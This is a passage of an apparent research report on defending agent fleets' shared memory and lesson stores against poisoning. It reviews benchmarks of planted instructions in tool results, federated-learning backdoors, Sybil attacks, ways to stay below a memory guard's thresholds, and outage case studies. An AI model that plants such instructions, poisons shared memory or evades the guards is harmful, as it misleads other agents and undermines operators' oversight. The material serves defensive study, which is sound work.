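Chen and colleagues tried a defence that accepts a new pattern only if the supporting sessions come from at least three users in three separate groups. It rejects patterns that depend mostly on one source and penalises sessions with very similar text. In 25 trials where all the hostile records came from one group, the defence reduced the attacker's successes from 25 to none. It also accepted the one genuine pattern they tried, which had support from five varied sessions.

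The test included only one genuine pattern, which is too few to show how often the check would reject good lessons. It also assumed that the system already knew which accounts belonged together, which is hard to determine if an attacker uses Sybils (false accounts under one person's control). Three hostile records were enough to poison the skill, so an attacker could submit one from each of three false accounts and make them look independent. Byzantine-robust rules, which federated learning uses to combine contributions when some participants may send anything, also depend on limiting how many participants one attacker controls.

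Requiring independent support can keep out true claims even when there are no Sybils. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for admitting claims to a store shared by six agents. Rules that required two independent sources admitted 12 to 31 percent of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5 to 13 percent of true ones. Some true claims had only one source, and these rules can't distinguish them from false claims that also have only one.

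Requiring several instances to find the same lesson adds little extra work when the problem is common. If three instances had to discover the build order separately before the store accepted it, the fleet would spend 30 minutes on discovery instead of ten, and would still save most of the 167 hours. But a second instance might never confirm a lesson about a problem that arises once a year.

The most effective rule in Li and colleagues' comparison admitted a claim only if its source was labeled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Agents that relied on the store gave the false answer 6 to 9 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 22 to 47 percent under the other rules that still let them answer questions. But the rule could not detect a false label. Admitting a false claim is serious because agents repeated it 97 to 99 percent of the time when nothing in the store contradicted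 it.

Another approach is to have other users examine a lesson instead of waiting for them to discover it themselves. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each user or agent can endorse an entry once, after seeing its exact content. An entry with enough endorsements becomes available to everyone without further checks. If someone rejects an entry, the system pauses its promotion and refers the dispute to a panel of later users. In a trial with up to 90 agents, none of the injections tested gained enough endorsements, and the resulting store helped new agents with unfamiliar telecom support tasks.

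Jiang and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the risk of promoting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows. One assumption limits how many identities the attacker can ever obtain, so an operator must still make false accounts hard to create. An endorsed entry can also be false, because endorsement records only that someone authorised it.

### Five memory systems under the same attack

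Success rates from different poisoning experiments are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* gives the example of InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded 76.6 percent of the time when the agent retrieved the planted memory, but 35.6 percent overall.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the same attacks on five memory systems. The benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. An agent encounters a planted instruction once, in the result of a tool call, and the researchers track whether the memory system stores it, whether later searches return it, and whether the agent follows it. The table shows results for one model on sequences within a single field. The last column covers instructions that another model tuned to each memory system.

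| Memory system | What it keeps | Stored the instruction (% of sequences) | Retrieved it (% of later tasks) | Followed it (% of later tasks) | Followed it after tuning (% of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 99 | 90 | 21 | 44 |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 98 | 86 | 20 | 30 |
| Letta | A core memory, conversations and an archive | 99 | 65 | 15 | 46 |
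| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98 | 33 | 8 | 9 |

All five systems were vulnerable, but the degree depended heavily on their design. Mem0 often lost the instruction when it reduced a session to facts. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, and these often omitted the instruction. Agents using Graphiti followed the instruction least often with all four models tested. Tuning affected Letta most, mainly by making the agent more likely to obey the instruction after reading it. Letta's searches returned the instruction only slightly more often.

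Harmless material already in memory gave some protection. When the agents began with about 50 earlier conversations and then did tasks from several fields, they followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and with Letta they never followed it. But because these longer runs included many tasks, the agent with Memora still followed the instruction at least once in 45 percent of them.

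Yang and colleagues tested one agent's own memory, without other users or defences, so their rates don't apply directly to a fleet. Even Graphiti's rate of 1.5 percent with a full memory would mean about 150 incidents a day in a fleet doing 10,000 tasks a day. A shared store would probably return the instruction less often if it served many kinds of work, but might return it more often if it served a single repository.

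Agents that retrieved the planted instruction also sometimes copied it into new memories. With A-MEM, 40 percent of the later tasks that retrieved the instruction received at least one of these copies, and tuning raised this to 63 percent.

The survey describes two experiments on cleaning up in such cases. In one, removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all, of it.

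The second experiment shows how much useful material such a cleanup can destroy. A system called LinEra deletes every memory derived from a deleted source. When each memory summarised a whole session, deleting 1 percent of the conversation turns erased 73 percent of the derived memories and halved the score on later questions until the system rebuilt those memories. When each memory covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8 percent of the derived memories and barely changed the score. Short lessons with few sources are therefore easier to clean up than a long skill that merges hundreds of sessions.

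### Guarding the step from private to shared memory

A defence can also check a memory each time it reaches a new reader. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that acts when an agent writes a memory, when a search returns it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent is about to use it. The guard uses fixed rules to score each memory's risk from its origin, history and wording. In the main tests, the attacker controlled three of the eight agents in each team.

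Checking at all four points worked much better than checking only search results. On a test of choosing actions in everyday apps, the team succeeded on 88.4 percent of tasks with all four checks and 65.0 percent with the search check alone. With all four checks, 0.1 percent of honest agents' answers were wrong after they retrieved a poisoned memory, compared with 21.6 percent with the search check alone.

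Removing the check on promotion did more harm than removing any of the other three. On questions about long conversation histories, removing it lowered task success from 73.6 to 60.0 percent and raised the share of damaged answers from 0.9 to 14.5 percent. Promotion lets many agents read one agent's bad memory, so a fleet with limited resources for checking should probably use them there.

The guard does little harm when nobody is attacking. Across five benchmarks and two models, its effect on task success ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7 points. In a small audit of five tasks on each of two benchmarks, it also reduced the text the models processed by 28 percent on one and 35 percent on the other.

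The guard's larger drawback is that it needs feedback on whether the team was right. After each task, it got this from the benchmark's answer key and used it to adjust its trust in the memories used. Without that feedback, success on the app test fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent, and the share of damaged answers rose from 0.1 to 16.3 percent. The guard lost most of its advantage over checking only search results, and it probably would in a fleet without an answer key too.

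Protection was also weaker in larger groups. With 30 agents, the guard reduced the share of damaged answers only from 26.5 to 23.2 percent, and with 50 agents from 24.3 to 21.8 percent. In a test of attacks through tools, the guard still left 56 percent of answers damaged with one of the two models, compared with 32 percent for PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions in retrieved text.

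The guard also relies on accurate records of where each memory came from. Xiong and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who could forge those records. They acknowledge that someone who knew the guard's rules might write memories that stay below its thresholds.

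## Federated learning as a precedent for filtering bad contributions

Most defences against planted lessons are new, and researchers have tested each against only a few kinds of attack. A similar problem arises in federated learning, where many devices train one model without sending their data to anyone. Researchers have studied since 2017 how to combine the devices' contributions when some may be false, and they have proved what several rules can and can't achieve. But these rules work on lists of numbers, so it isn't obvious how much of this research applies to lessons written in English.

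### How devices train a model together

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people actually type, but that includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning therefore keeps this data on the phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data and returns only an update, which is the change to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to phones with more data, and applies the result to the model.

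This procedure, called federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which devices report after every training step. It worked because all the phones in a round started from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result was bad, but averaging two that had started from the same weights produced a model better than either. FedSkillGit had a similar problem when a language model merged ten documents its clients had developed separately.

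McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates to later work.

### Why an average fails

Suppose five phones send updates for a single weight. Four honest phones send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker's phone sends 100. The average is 20.8. An attacker who can guess the other updates can choose the average. The honest updates add up to 4.0, so sending 21 would make the average 5.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a rule multiplies each update by a fixed nonzero number and adds the results, a single Byzantine contributor, meaning one that may send anything, can make the rule produce any value. The contributor need not be malicious. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biased local data among the possible causes of Byzantine behavior.

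Other rules limit the damage by ignoring extreme values.

| Rule | What the server does | Result for the five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all five and divides by five | 20.8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.03 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

A real model has millions of weights. The server takes the median or trimmed mean of each weight separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates.

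Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum after finding that two attackers working together can defeat a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In the example, the attacker who sent 100 moved the average to 20.8. Suppose an accomplice joins with a sixth phone and sends 20.8, so the average of all six updates is still 20.8. The average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the accomplice's update.

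Krum prevents this by leaving distant updates out of the comparison. With n participants, of whom at most f are Byzantine, the score of update Vᵢ is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ.

The server uses the update with the lowest score. If there is a tie, it takes the one from the lowest-numbered participant. For the original five phones, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score covers the two closest updates.

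| Update | Two closest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (first phone) | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0² + 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| 1.0 (fourth phone) | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0² + 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 98.9² + 99² = 19,582.21 |

The first and fourth phones tie, so Krum picks the first phone's update of 1.0.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n participants are Byzantine, so that every score includes at least one distance to an honest update. It can therefore tolerate one Byzantine participant out of five, or 48 out of 100. If the honest updates also vary little compared with their average size, the update Krum selects points on average in roughly the right direction, and the model keeps improving.

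### What the median and trimmed mean guarantee

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much error remains under the other two rules. Suppose n participants each have s training examples from the same source, and a share α of the participants is Byzantine. Ignoring constants, the error with the trimmed mean is about

α/√s + 1/√(sn).

The α/√s term is the harm that Byzantine participants can do, and the 1/√(sn) term is the ordinary error from limited data. The median's error has an additional 1/s term, which matters when each participant has few examples. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, no rule can improve on the trimmed mean by more than constant or logarithmic factors. However, the trimmed mean requires the operator to know an upper limit on α, while the median doesn't.

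With 100 participants, 100 examples each and 10 percent Byzantine participants, the error from limited data and the error from Byzantine participants are both 0.01. If the group grows to 10,000 with the same Byzantine share, the error from limited data falls to 0.001, but the Byzantine error stays at 0.01. Adding participants therefore reduces the Byzantine error only if the Byzantine share falls.

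Yin and colleagues also tested the rules on handwritten digits, with the data divided among 40 machines. Two of the machines trained on reversed labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. This lowered accuracy with averaging from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. With the same two machines included, accuracy was 87.2 percent using the median and 86.9 percent using the trimmed mean.

These guarantees weaken in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that they depend on strong assumptions about how each weight's updates vary. Under weaker assumptions, the error from treating each weight separately can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights, that factor is 1,000.

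### Attacks that pass the filters

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor instead of ruining the model. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen, for example by labelling cars that have racing stripes as birds. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called model replacement. The attacker trains a model that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, then multiplies its update to offset the server's averaging. If the server averages 100 updates, the attacker multiplies its own by about 100, and the shared model becomes nearly identical to the attacker's.

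One attacker taking part in one round was enough to make the backdoor work every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers made the backdoor work half the time. Attackers who could only feed false data into normal training needed 400 participants for the same result. Many systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects users' privacy but prevents the server from finding a suspicious update or tracing it to its sender.

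Krum can make a backdoor easier to plant. It uses a single update instead of an average, so if it selects a malicious update, the other updates don't dilute it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an experiment with ten participants in which Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The resulting model still did its normal task well, so a test of overall accuracy would have missed the attack.

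*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do damage without sending extreme values. Suppose four honest phones send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for one weight, so the median is 1.0. A fifth phone that sends 0.7 looks normal, since an honest phone sent the same number, but it lowers the median to 0.9. An attacker can make such a shift in every weight and every round. With 20 percent of participants corrupt, small coordinated shifts cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent. Such shifts could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy, and the defences of the time detected neither attack.

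Taking the median of the updates can even move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and hostile updates of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the range of the honest updates, as the theory guarantees, but has the opposite sign to their average.

### When honest participants differ

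The guarantees for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that honest participants have similar data, but phone users type different things. Because their honest updates vary, these methods can miss a false update or mistake an honest one for false.

Suppose ten participants send updates and up to two may be Byzantine. Eight send 1 and two send 3. If the two who sent 3 are lying, the honest average is 1. But the liars could be two of those who sent 1, while the 3s come from honest users with unusual data, which makes the honest average (6 × 1 + 2 × 3)/8, or 1.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so if it returns 1, which is right in the first case, it is off by 0.5 in the second.

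Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this limit in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. If f of the n participants are attackers, no rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the variance is 0.75 and f/(n − 2f) is one third, so the limit is 0.25, the square of 0.5. With 100 participants, the limit rises from 0.125 times the variance for 10 attackers to twice the variance for 40.

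Bareilles and colleagues were also the first to prove that MultiKrum is robust. This popular variant of Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of using only one. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, averaging the best 90 updates gives a worst-case squared error between 0.5 and 2.6 times the variance, compared with 1.2 to 6.6 times for Krum.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a way to make honest updates look more alike. The server averages the updates in small random groups, then applies a robust rule to the group averages. But one Byzantine member can spoil a whole group. If 100 participants form pairs, 10 attackers can spoil 10 of the 50 averages, raising their share from 10 to 20 percent.

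### How strong are real attackers?

Many of these attacks are designed for an attacker who controls a large share of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, argues that this is unrealistic for a service with a very large number of phones, because taking over a phone is hard. When a realistic share of devices was compromised, simple defences that added little overhead were often enough to protect a model's overall accuracy.

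One such defence, norm bounding, shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. With a limit of 1.5, the attacker's update of 100 in the first example is reduced to 1.5, and the average is 1.1 instead of 20.8. If the attacker is one of 1,000 participants and the other 999 average 1.0, the overall average is 1.0005.

This argument is weaker for backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used eight attackers, only 0.01 percent of the participants. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, cites two papers whose titles reflect the dispute. One is "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and the other's title includes the reply "Yes, you really can".

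*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the model keeps learning from honest participants. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1 percent of participants could keep the model from unlearning the backdoor.

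Defences now also cover language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences as participants fine-tuned small models to sort news stories and questions by topic. The attackers kept their updates close to the current model to avoid detection. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 rounds.

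| Defence | How it treats updates | News, Qwen-2.5 | News, Llama-3.2 | Questions, Qwen-2.5 | Questions, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Averages those in the densest cluster | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to participants whose updates keep pointing the same way | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | Weights them by agreement with an update from the server's own clean data | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
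| HMP-GAE (new) | Gives less weight to those that don't fit learned patterns among groups | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

Multi-Krum came last in every column. The new method beat the best older defence by a modest 0.7 to 1.2 points. FoolsGold and FLTrust also use information that Krum ignores, such as a participant's history or a trusted set of data. A curator of an agent store can apply similar defences by penalising near-identical sessions or testing a lesson on tasks with known answers.

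### What changes when the contribution is text

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all depend on similar numbers having similar meanings. Text has no agreed measure of similarity in meaning. Embeddings are the usual substitute, but with them Krum could treat the reversed build order as a close neighbour of the correct one and pick it. Two correct lessons about different subjects would also be far apart.

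A rare true lesson is in the same position as the two honest participants who sent 3. If 990 instances report on common tools and ten describe an unusual database fault, a filter for outliers removes those ten, which are the most informative reports. Brito and Baquero (2026) make this point in *When Latent Agents Lie*, where each agent holds part of the evidence for a question and an honest agent may be an outlier because it saw something the others didn't. In their tests, removing an essential agent changed 10 of 21 answers that had been correct. The independent-support check for SkillClaw has the same weakness.

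Averaging also dilutes a bad update. With norm bounding, one attacker among 1,000 participants moved the average by 0.05 percent. Lessons aren't averaged, so an agent that loads a planted lesson reads all of it, and 999 legitimate lessons about other subjects don't weaken its effect.

False identities are also easier to create in an agent store. If there are 1,000 honest participants, an attacker must control 998 more to break the condition 2f + 2 < n. Taking over that many phones is hard, but registering that many accounts may not be. If only three honest users have reported a rare fault, one false account is enough to break the condition.

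### What text makes easier

Anyone with access can read a lesson, unlike a weight update, but this helps only if the reader recognises the danger, which SkillClaw's curator models usually didn't. A store can also test each lesson separately, for example by running both build orders on a clean machine. In federated learning, the server can test the combined model, but a backdoor appears only on inputs that the tester may never think to try. The poisoning experiments with cued tasks showed that a lesson can also have a hidden trigger, but the lesson's wording may reveal it.

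Written lessons are also easier to trace. McMahan and colleagues observe that a server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so phones could send theirs through an anonymity network. A lesson store can record which account each lesson came from and withdraw all the lessons from one account. This ability matters more for a lesson store than for a federated model, because later training may weaken a backdoor in the model, but adding lessons on other subjects leaves a planted lesson unchanged.

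The robust rules are still useful for combining numerical scores of lessons. Suppose ten clients test a proposed skill. Nine find that it lowers their scores by 2 points, and one falsely reports a gain of 50. The average change is a gain of 3.2 points, so a server using the average would publish the skill, while one using the median, a loss of 2, would reject it. FederatedSkill could combine clients' reported scores in this way, but not the text of their edits. Like the pooled average in the bandit calculation, a median can still override an honest minority.

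### Language-model agents that judge one another

Jo and Park tested robust scoring in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). Worker agents answered a question, and evaluator agents scored each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicted known facts. The system combined the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' lists of scores. Dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a dishonest worker and zero to everyone else.

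On one example question with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when the researchers added six dishonest evaluators. When they added a seventh, it chose the dishonest worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The false score lists were identical while the honest ones varied, which probably pulled the geometric median towards the false ones. A plain median of each answer's total score might have resisted them. With seven false scores among 15, the median for the best answer would have been the lowest honest total, 66, and the median for the dishonest answer would have been the highest honest total, 39.

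The dishonest answers were also easy to spot, because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Even so, the honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones. A plausible false lesson would be harder to score.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent answers a question, then reads its neighbours' answers and scores them from 0 to 1. It discards up to three that score below its own answer, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats the process for six rounds. The researchers compared this method with CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence each agent reports, using attackers that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence.

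The table shows the percentage accuracy of the strongest honest agents when all seven agents could read one another's answers. The last row had three attackers, and each of the other rows had one.

| Test and strong model | Trusting reported confidence: before → after | Scoring peers directly: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 competition problems, GPT-4o mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
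| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

Trusting contributors' claims about themselves was disastrous, but direct scoring prevented a collapse. Even so, in four of the five tests the strongest agents were less accurate at the end than before they read other agents' answers, though some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. Weaker agents gained more, as inexperienced agents did with ShareMem. The weaker agents' accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 55 percent.

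With this protection, seven agents need 91 model calls to answer one question over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each answers alone. In a lesson store, each check could serve many later uses, but judging would be harder. An agent can check a mathematical answer by working through the problem, but reading two build orders may not show which is right. Lee and colleagues prove that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer. These are the agent's own scores, so an overconfident agent can still discard correct answers. The experiments covered only groups of seven or nine agents, one kind of attack, and questions with definite answers.

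Brito and Baquero tested what happens when peers can't read everything they receive. Their agents sent a short text together with a large block of the model's internal state. On 65 questions, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 23.1 percent with text alone to 33.8 percent. A filter that read only the text missed tampering with the internal state. One attack, tuned to keep the internal state's values at a normal size, went undetected and cut the share of correct answers from 32.3 to 7.7 percent.

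Cryptographic signatures solved part of this problem. A signature check accepted all 774 honest packages and rejected all 295 that the researchers had altered in transit, but it could not stop a dishonest agent from signing false content. Provenance records in a lesson store likewise show who contributed a lesson and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it is true.

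## When one faulty update reached a whole fleet

Robust scoring and signatures protect a fleet against untrusted contributors, but they don't help when the fault comes from the company running the fleet. Security and cloud companies have sent out such faults several times and have published detailed accounts of how one small file stopped machines around the world. In each case below, the file held data or settings, not program code. A written lesson is similar, because it changes what an agent does without changing its program.

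### McAfee's faulty virus file

Antivirus programs recognise malicious files by checking them against a list of known threats, which the vendor updates constantly. On April 21, 2010, at 6 a.m. Pacific time, the security company McAfee released version 5958 of its list. One new entry was meant to catch the virus W32/Wecorl.a, but it also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs in order to run. Many office computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3 lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

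McAfee withdrew the list within five hours, according to a company statement published by Krebs on Security. It released a corrected one the same day, but computers that kept restarting couldn't easily download it. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes' manual work per machine. McAfee said less than half a percent of its business customers were affected and refused to say how many machines. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000, which would mean 150,000 hours of repairs. One multinational reportedly had 50,000 computers restarting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update*.

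eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reports that the fault spared companies that had left one of the program's scanning options off, which was the default.

McAfee had tested the list before releasing it. In AFP's *McAfee* (2010), an executive explains that a recent change to the company's test environment had let the fault through. McAfee promised extra checks for any update that affects critical system files, though IEEE Spectrum's writer recalled that the company had made a similar promise after a false alarm in 2008.

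### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. In 2024, the company sent out two kinds of update for the sensor. New program code went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike skipped these stages for files of detection rules so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

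In February 2024, a code release introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the code supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because they all used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The first four rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

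At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the last field. A checking program approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had relied on the checking program, the tests from March and the success of the earlier rules.

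CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines ran critical services. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so a machine could crash again before it received the corrected file, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand. Ten days after the faulty update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again.

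### Settings that spread in seconds

Google Cloud provides computing services to other companies. Before Google Cloud answers a request, a program named Service Control checks the customer's permissions and usage limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on this program's failure. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of limit check and released the code region by region. The release went smoothly because no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty code did not run.

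At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Usage limits apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control began to crash and restart everywhere.

Engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere, using an emergency switch Google had built in. But in the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. All regions but one recovered within two hours and the last took three, according to Google's first statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). GitLab, a Google customer that hosts software projects, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025).

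Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and helps the sites block bots. A machine-learning model scores each request using the features listed in a file. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file, and the query that builds the list began to return duplicates. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model normally used about 60 features, and the program that read the file could handle at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed.

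Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, and because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also happened to go down. The network kept recovering because they were changing the database one part at a time, so a new file could be good or bad depending on which part produced it. About three hours after the failures began, the engineers stopped the bad files and restored an old one.

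Changing the database gradually did not protect customers, because each file it produced went to the whole network at once. An agent company would make the same mistake if it tried a new curator on 1 percent of sessions but let every agent read the lessons that curator wrote.

| Company and date | Speed of spread | Known reach | Time to withdraw | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Not published | Under 0.5% of business customers; guesses of up to 300,000 machines | Under 5 hours | Most machines by the next day, by McAfee's estimate |
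| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million devices in 78 minutes | 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Every region within seconds | Customers worldwide; no count published | 40 minutes | About three hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The whole network, with a new file every five minutes | Most of its core traffic; no count published | About three hours | Just under six hours |

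### Data that skipped the checks for code

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released program code in stages but sent data or settings to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's first review accurately describes its rules file as "not code or a kernel driver", but the sensor acted on the file's contents, so a mistake in it could crash a computer just as a mistake in code could. McAfee's case is different because it tested its file, but the test missed the fault.

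Cloudflare (2026) describes a gap in its procedures. New code first handles only employees' traffic, then a growing share of customers' traffic, and the system can restore the old version without human help. But a change of settings reached 90 percent of the company's servers within seconds. On December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another such change cut off 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company made that change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

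Agent stores can have the same gap. A company may spend weeks testing a new model, then let one of its agents write a line of text that changes how every other agent works from the next session. Copilot's agents, for example, read one another's memories without anyone approving them first.

Speed is also harder to justify for most lessons than for security rules, because no attacker benefits from the delay. In the build-order example, a thousand instances need the lesson over a month, or about 1.4 an hour. A three-hour delay would leave about four of them to work out the order themselves, which would take 40 minutes in total. A warning about harm that is already happening should go out faster, although Cloudflare's second outage shows that an urgent fix can also be faulty.

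All four companies changed their procedures afterwards. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, lets customers decide when to accept them, and tests every field with something other than a wildcard. Google promised to spread global data gradually and to use switches to turn on new functions for a few projects at a time. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases settings gradually, monitors the results, and restores the old settings if something goes wrong. Its programs now also keep using the last good file if they can't read a new one.

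Such improvements can themselves cause outages. McAfee's faulty list got through because of a change to its testing, and Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on February 20, 2026, to its project to make releases safer. As part of that project, Cloudflare replaced a risky manual procedure with an automatic one, which failed.

Keeping the last good version would also do little against a bad lesson. Cloudflare's program can detect that a file is too large to read, but that kind of check would not catch the reversed build order, which is a readable sentence.

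### Staged release and automatic rollback

A staged release usually starts with a small group. If that group does no worse than the rest of the fleet, the change goes to perhaps 10 percent of the fleet, then half, then everyone. With automatic rollback, a program compares the groups and restores the previous version as soon as failures pass a set limit.

Suppose a company runs a fleet of 10,000 instances, each doing four tasks an hour that a new lesson affects. The lesson is faulty, and staff withdraw it after 30 minutes. If the company gave the lesson to every instance at once, they would do 20,000 tasks with it before it was withdrawn. If the company started with 1 percent of the instances, they would do 200. Similarly, if CrowdStrike had been able to stop its update at 1 percent of the devices it reached, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

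A small group also produces less evidence. Suppose that 2 percent of tasks normally fail and that the lesson raises this to 4 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of tasks needed in each of two equal groups is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. One percent of the fleet does 400 of these tasks an hour, so the test takes nearly three hours. Comparing the small group with the whole of the remaining fleet would shorten the wait somewhat.

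During those three hours, the lesson causes about 23 extra failures. If every instance had the lesson, it would cause 800 extra failures an hour.

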